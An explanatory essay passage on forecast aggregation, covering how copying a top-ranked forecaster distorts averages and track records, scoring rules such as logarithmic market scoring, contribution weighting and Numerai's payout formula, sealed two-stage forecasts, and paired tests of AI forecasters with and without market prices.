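All these corrections assume that forecasters go on behaving as they did before. But publishing scores or weights shows everyone whom to copy.

Suppose ten independent forecasters each have an error variance of 100, and their average has an error variance of 10. One of them tops the rankings by luck, and the other nine then move their forecasts halfway towards the leader's. Each follower's error variance falls from 100 to 50, so their scores improve. But the leader's judgment now makes up 55% of the simple average, and the average's error variance rises from 10 to 32.5.

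Weighting by accuracy barely helps. The followers now score better than the leader, so each gets twice the leader's weight. The leader's own weight falls to about 5%, but half of every follower's forecast still comes from the leader, so the leader's total influence is 53%. The error variance is 30.2, three times what it was before anyone copied.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study what happens when people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. If the group reaches a consensus, each person's first opinion has a fixed share in it. This share, or influence, satisfies

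*sⱼ* = Σ *sᵢTᵢⱼ*,

where *Tᵢⱼ* is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. Influence therefore depends on who listens as well as on how many people do. An obscure newsletter can have a great deal of influence if the top-ranked forecaster relies on it.

Golub and Jackson prove that, if initial opinions are independent and right on average, the consensus of a growing group approaches the truth only if its most influential member's influence shrinks towards zero. Suppose everyone gives 20% of their weight to one leader and spreads the rest evenly over the whole group. The leader keeps at least 20% of the influence however many people join, so the consensus can never be more accurate than the average of 25 independent forecasters.

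The variance-minimising formula could, in principle, undo the effect of copying among the ten forecasters by giving each follower a weight of 0.2 and the leader a weight of −0.8. These weights cancel the leader's excess influence and bring the error variance back to 10. But they are right only while the followers keep moving exactly halfway towards the leader. If the followers notice that copying no longer benefits them and return to their own judgment, the same weights produce an error variance of 100, no better than picking one forecaster at random.

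## Which scoring rules and procedures keep track records informative?

A track record can reveal a forecaster's own judgment if copying earns no credit, or if the record includes what the forecaster believed before there was anything to copy. Scoring rules can help remove the credit for copying, and organisers can help capture those earlier beliefs through the way they collect forecasts.

### Subtracting the market's score

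A tempting fix is to subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market's, as Foresight Arena does. But if everyone answers the same questions, this doesn't change the ranking. Let *A* be the market's Brier score, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the scores of two forecasters. The gap between their adjusted scores is

(*A* − *B*₁) − (*A* − *B*₂) = *B*₂ − *B*₁.

The market's score cancels out, so whoever had the better Brier score is still ahead by the same amount.

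*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* illustrates this with the 130 AI model setups that ForecastBench tested in July 2024. GPT-4o came first with or without the subtraction. It had seen the market price, as had 14 of the top 15 setups, and its forecasts added no measurable information to that price.

Subtracting the market's score from each person's can change the ranking when people answer different questions. Among 23 superforecasters, one ranked 15th by Brier score but first after subtraction, because the market's forecasts were poor on that person's questions. Subtraction corrects for question difficulty, though, and a fuller correction ranked the same person sixth.

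The subtraction is still useful because it shows what score a forecaster would get by adding no information. Dominus recommends that ForecastBench show this score on its leaderboard so that readers can see who falls below it.

### Paying for changes to the price

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes a market scoring rule, which compares each forecaster with whoever forecast just before them. An organiser posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. This difference can be negative, so forecasters must first deposit the most they could lose.

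Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours a version that pays

*b* ln(*r*/*q*),

where *q* is the probability that the old forecast gave to what actually happened, *r* is the probability that the new one gave it, and *b* sets the size of the payments. Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the forecast stands at 60%. Jana raises it to 80%, Karl repeats her figure, and Lena lowers it to 70%:

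| Forecaster | Change | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 60% to 80% | +$288 | −$693 |
| Karl | none | $0 | $0 |
| Lena | 80% to 70% | −$134 | +$405 |
| All three | 60% to 70% | +$154 | −$288 |

If the event really has an 80% chance, Jana can expect to make about $92. Karl has the same Brier score but earns nothing. The organiser's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part.

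This rule also rewards speed. If Jana and Karl reached the same view from the same news report, but Karl submitted his forecast a minute later, he would earn nothing. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a blog post about this rule, suggests reducing *b* after key information becomes public, since the organiser then gets that information for free. That would shrink the reward for being first to repeat the news, but only if the organiser acted before the forecasters did.

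Profits don't prove that traders used their own judgment either. York's head of department would have earned nothing by repeating this market's price, but could have made money by being the first to trade on the bookmakers' odds.

### What the crowd loses without someone

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, compare a crowd's score with and without each person. They call the difference that person's contribution and use it to set trust weights.

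Suppose nine people give an event a 30% chance, Mia gives it 80%, and it happens. The group's average is 35%, with a squared error of 0.4225. Without Mia, the average would be 30%, with a squared error of 0.49, so her contribution is to reduce the error by 0.0675.

Mia's credit depends on what the others forecast. If one of the nine had also said 80%, she would have contributed 0.055, and if four had, only 0.026. Her credit would be the same whether they reached 80% by themselves or copied her, so someone who copies the crowd's best dissenter gets as much credit as the dissenter.

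Budescu and Chen tested the measure on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They analysed 420 people who had answered at least ten of 104 questions, a minimum meant to limit the role of luck. Their method ignores everyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest by the size of their contribution. To forecast each question, they set the weights using the other 103. Converted to Brier scores, the results were:

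| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Weights based on contribution | 0.117 |
| Simple average of people with positive contributions | 0.135 |
| Simple average of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights based on past scores, top scorers only | 0.199 |
| Weights based on past scores, all 420 | 0.227 |

Weighting people by contribution gave a Brier score 28% lower than the simple average's, and more than half of that improvement came from choosing whom to include. Weighting by past scores did worse than not weighting. Budescu and Chen argue that people's scores mostly rise and fall together and so barely distinguish one person from another, whereas contribution depends on the cases where someone differs from the crowd.

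In a stricter test on 90 later questions, the weights for each question were based only on questions that had already been resolved. Budescu and Chen put the improvement at 39%, but the average scores they report imply about 26%, from 0.164 to 0.121. The method beat the simple average on 71 of the 90 questions. It did worse on the 16 economic questions, with a Brier score of 0.214 against 0.163.

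They also applied the method to professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth. It improved the inflation forecasts by about 7%. For growth, neither the weighted forecast nor the simple average did better than giving every possible range the same probability, so the forecasters probably had little expertise in predicting it. Chen's slides, *Contribution weighted model*, report that the method works best when the crowd contains expertise.

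A forecaster's contribution to a group can differ greatly from their ordinary score. In the inflation data, 15 of the 76 forecasters with at least ten forecasts scored worse than someone who gave every range the same probability, yet on average they improved the group's combined forecast. An employer looking for one adviser should avoid them, but someone combining many forecasts might want to keep them.

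### Numerai's payments for contribution

Numerai, which runs a hedge fund, pays outsiders for this kind of contribution. Participants submit predictions of share returns and can stake the company's cryptocurrency on them. Numerai combines the staked predictions into its Meta Model, giving more weight to larger stakes, and trades on the result. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* explains that under an earlier payment rule, a participant could earn large payouts while adding little information to the fund's portfolio.

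The company first measured contribution by leaving each participant out in turn, as Budescu and Chen did. Numerai's *MMC(2)*, a forum post, announced a different method, which removes whatever the Meta Model can explain from a submission and scores what remains. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation. If the predictions and the returns are all on a standard scale, it simplifies to

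contribution = *c* − *ρk*,

where *c* is the submission's correlation with returns, *ρ* is its correlation with the Meta Model, and *k* is the Meta Model's own correlation with returns. In this invented example, *k* is 0.03:

| Submission | Correlation with returns | Correlation with the Meta Model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Close imitation | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.003 |
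| Less accurate but different | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Useless alone, often opposed to the Meta Model | 0 | −0.5 | 0.015 |

The last submission can't predict returns by itself, but it earns the most because it cancels some of the Meta Model's mistakes. Being different isn't enough, because random predictions would have an expected contribution of zero. But their scores would vary more than those of a close imitation, so a few would look good by luck.

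Numerai pays for accuracy as well. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the return on a stake since the round that opened on 6 November 2026 is

8 × accuracy + 32 × contribution,

with a maximum gain of 200% and a maximum loss of 100%. Both scores come from predictions from which Numerai has removed certain shared patterns. Someone who imitated the Meta Model perfectly and had an accuracy of 0.03 would still earn 24%.

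When Numerai announced that it would pay for contribution alone, participants objected in the forum thread *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*. One predicted that people would retrain their models every round to chase whatever the Meta Model was missing. Another warned that the Meta Model would then shift only because everyone was chasing its gaps. For example, if most models relied on one pattern, a second pattern would pay better until most participants had switched to it, and then the first would pay better again. These were only predictions, but they give a reason to keep some reward for accuracy. Numerai also planned, from 14 November, to cut the gains of models whose predictions change a lot between rounds, which might discourage such chasing.

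It is hard to tell whether paying for contribution has improved the Meta Model. In both January 2026 and November, Numerai changed the payment formula and what participants had to predict at the same time, so comparing results before and after can't separate the two effects. Influence may also shift slowly. One participant in the thread calculated that 33 of the 50 largest stakeholders had below-average results but together made up almost half of the Meta Model.

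Numerai's *Scoring* explains that nobody can delete a model's past results, because a record means little if its owner can erase the bad parts. But participants can start new models whenever they like. If someone runs 20 independent models that have no skill, and each has a 5% chance of producing a good record, the chance that at least one does is 64%. An observer should therefore ask to see all of a participant's models.

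### Noise in measures of contribution

Measures of contribution are often too noisy to rank individuals. The ForecastBench preprint checked this by splitting the questions in each of 25 rounds into random halves and ranking the AI models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for Brier scores but only 0.09 for incremental information.

Part of the reason may be that these models barely differed in what they added to the price. No measure can reliably rank forecasters that are almost the same, so this one might work better for a more varied group. The preprint recommends publishing both Brier scores and incremental information, but using incremental information only to compare groups.

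It also warns that forecasters who choose their own questions can earn credit by answering only those where they expect the market price to be wrong. Forecasters who can choose which of several markets serves as the reference have a similar advantage. Organisers can prevent both by fixing in advance the questions, the reference forecast and the time at which the price is recorded.

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces noise by scoring people against the best combination of everyone else's forecasts, and uses the outcomes only to find that combination. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, a forecaster says 6%, and it happens. The usual squared error is 0.88. If the others' combined forecast is 4%, the squared error against that forecast is 0.0004. Srinivasan and colleagues found that these scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

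However, their theory assumes that forecasters are independent given the truth. Suppose nine forecasters follow a source that gives a probability of 40%, while a tenth correctly forecasts 70%. The others' combined forecast is 40%, so the tenth gets a penalty of 0.09. A rule that removes luck in this way can therefore reward forecasters for sharing a mistake.

### Asking before showing the crowd's forecast

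Organisers can also record people's forecasts before anyone has a chance to copy, for example by hiding the crowd's forecast. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) reports that Metaculus usually hid its main combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, while a question was open. But forecasters could still see how other people's predictions had changed. Hiding one summary does little to prevent copying if people can work out much the same number from what they still see.

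Hiding useful information also has a cost, because people who can't see it will usually forecast worse. The drop can be large, as it was for the AI models that ForecastBench tested without prices. An organiser who wants accurate forecasts as well as informative records can instead ask twice:

1. Each person submits a first forecast, which the organiser seals so that nobody can change or read it.
2. The organiser shows everyone the crowd's forecast.
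3. Each person submits a final forecast.
4. The organiser scores both forecasts and publishes the two scores separately.

Suppose the crowd's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.17, and two people earn these scores:

| | Sealed first forecasts | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Ivan | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Their final forecasts are equally good, but Hana is the better choice for a question that has no crowd forecast. Ivan's record still has some value. He slightly improved on the crowd forecast after seeing it, so he may be good at spotting the crowd's mistakes.

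Both scores need to matter to the forecasters. If only the final score counts, Ivan has little reason to take care over his first forecast. If the organiser rewards improvement between the two, he has a reason to make the first forecast bad.

Asking for a sealed forecast first, and another after forecasters see the crowd's, takes more of their time and delays their learning from each other, but the sealed forecasts can't start a cascade. Hiding the crowd's forecast on a random fifth of questions takes less time. If hiding it worsens Brier scores on those questions by 0.06, the average over all questions worsens by only 0.012. However, a record of 100 questions then contains only 20 unaided forecasts, too few to learn much about one person. The organiser should choose the hidden questions at random, because forecasters might choose the easy ones.

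Sealing forecasts prevents copying only within one platform. A forecaster can still look up a betting market before submitting a first forecast, and people who read the same newspaper will still share its errors.

### Independent impressions and disclosed sources

People who discuss a question every day can't easily submit sealed forecasts, but they can still report two numbers. One is their independent impression, which is what they would believe if they gave no weight to other people's opinions. The other is their considered view, which takes those opinions into account.

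Separating people's independent impressions from the forecasts they give after hearing others helps prevent double counting. Suppose Nora says 80%. Omar's independent impression is 40%, but after hearing Nora he moves halfway and says 60%. A listener who averages 80% and 60% gets 70%, which gives Nora's judgment three quarters of the weight. Averaging Nora's 80% with Omar's independent 40% weights them equally and gives 60%.

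Independent impressions are weaker evidence than sealed forecasts, because people may not know how much others have influenced them. Someone who has heard "80%" can't simply forget it. Forecasters could also invent an impression afterwards to look original, so all forecasters should write their impressions down as early as possible.

Disclosing sources shows which forecasters depend on the same evidence. A useful disclosure would list any forecasts the forecaster had seen, with their figures and times, and the main reports or data used. An observer could then check whether the forecaster tended to reject mistakes in those sources, or limit the combined weight given to forecasters who relied on the same report. The experiments on shared sources suggest that readers often won't make this adjustment themselves, so someone has to do it for them.

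It is hard to verify whether forecasters have disclosed their sources, and paying them for their contribution makes them less willing to do so. A forecaster who has found an excellent source loses money if naming it lets everyone else use it. An organiser could keep disclosures private until the question closes, which would protect the forecaster for that question but not for later ones.

### Paired tests for AI forecasters

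Tests that ask the same question with and without a reference forecast, like those that hid market prices, are easier to run on AI systems than on people. A researcher can question a model in separate sessions, so the first answer won't affect the second. A person who has seen the reference can't forget it at will. Because the question is equally hard both times, a change in score is also easier to interpret than a difference between two forecasters who answered different questions.

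ForecastBench's paired runs showed that models score better when given the price, but not whether they copy it or weigh it sensibly as evidence. Showing a model different prices could help distinguish the two. Suppose it forecasts 58% when shown a price of 60%, and 44% when shown a price of 40%. Its forecast moved 14 points for a 20-point change in price, so it gives the price about 70% of the weight. If it follows false prices as closely as real ones, it probably isn't checking them. The researcher would need to repeat each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and prevent the model from finding the real price through a web search.

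Dominus notes that ForecastBench has no paired results for the outside teams that enter it. The organisers could require each team to submit a log of its system's prompts and searches, along with two sets of forecasts, one made without any market or crowd forecast. A team could still cheat, so the most reliable test would be for the organisers to run the system themselves.
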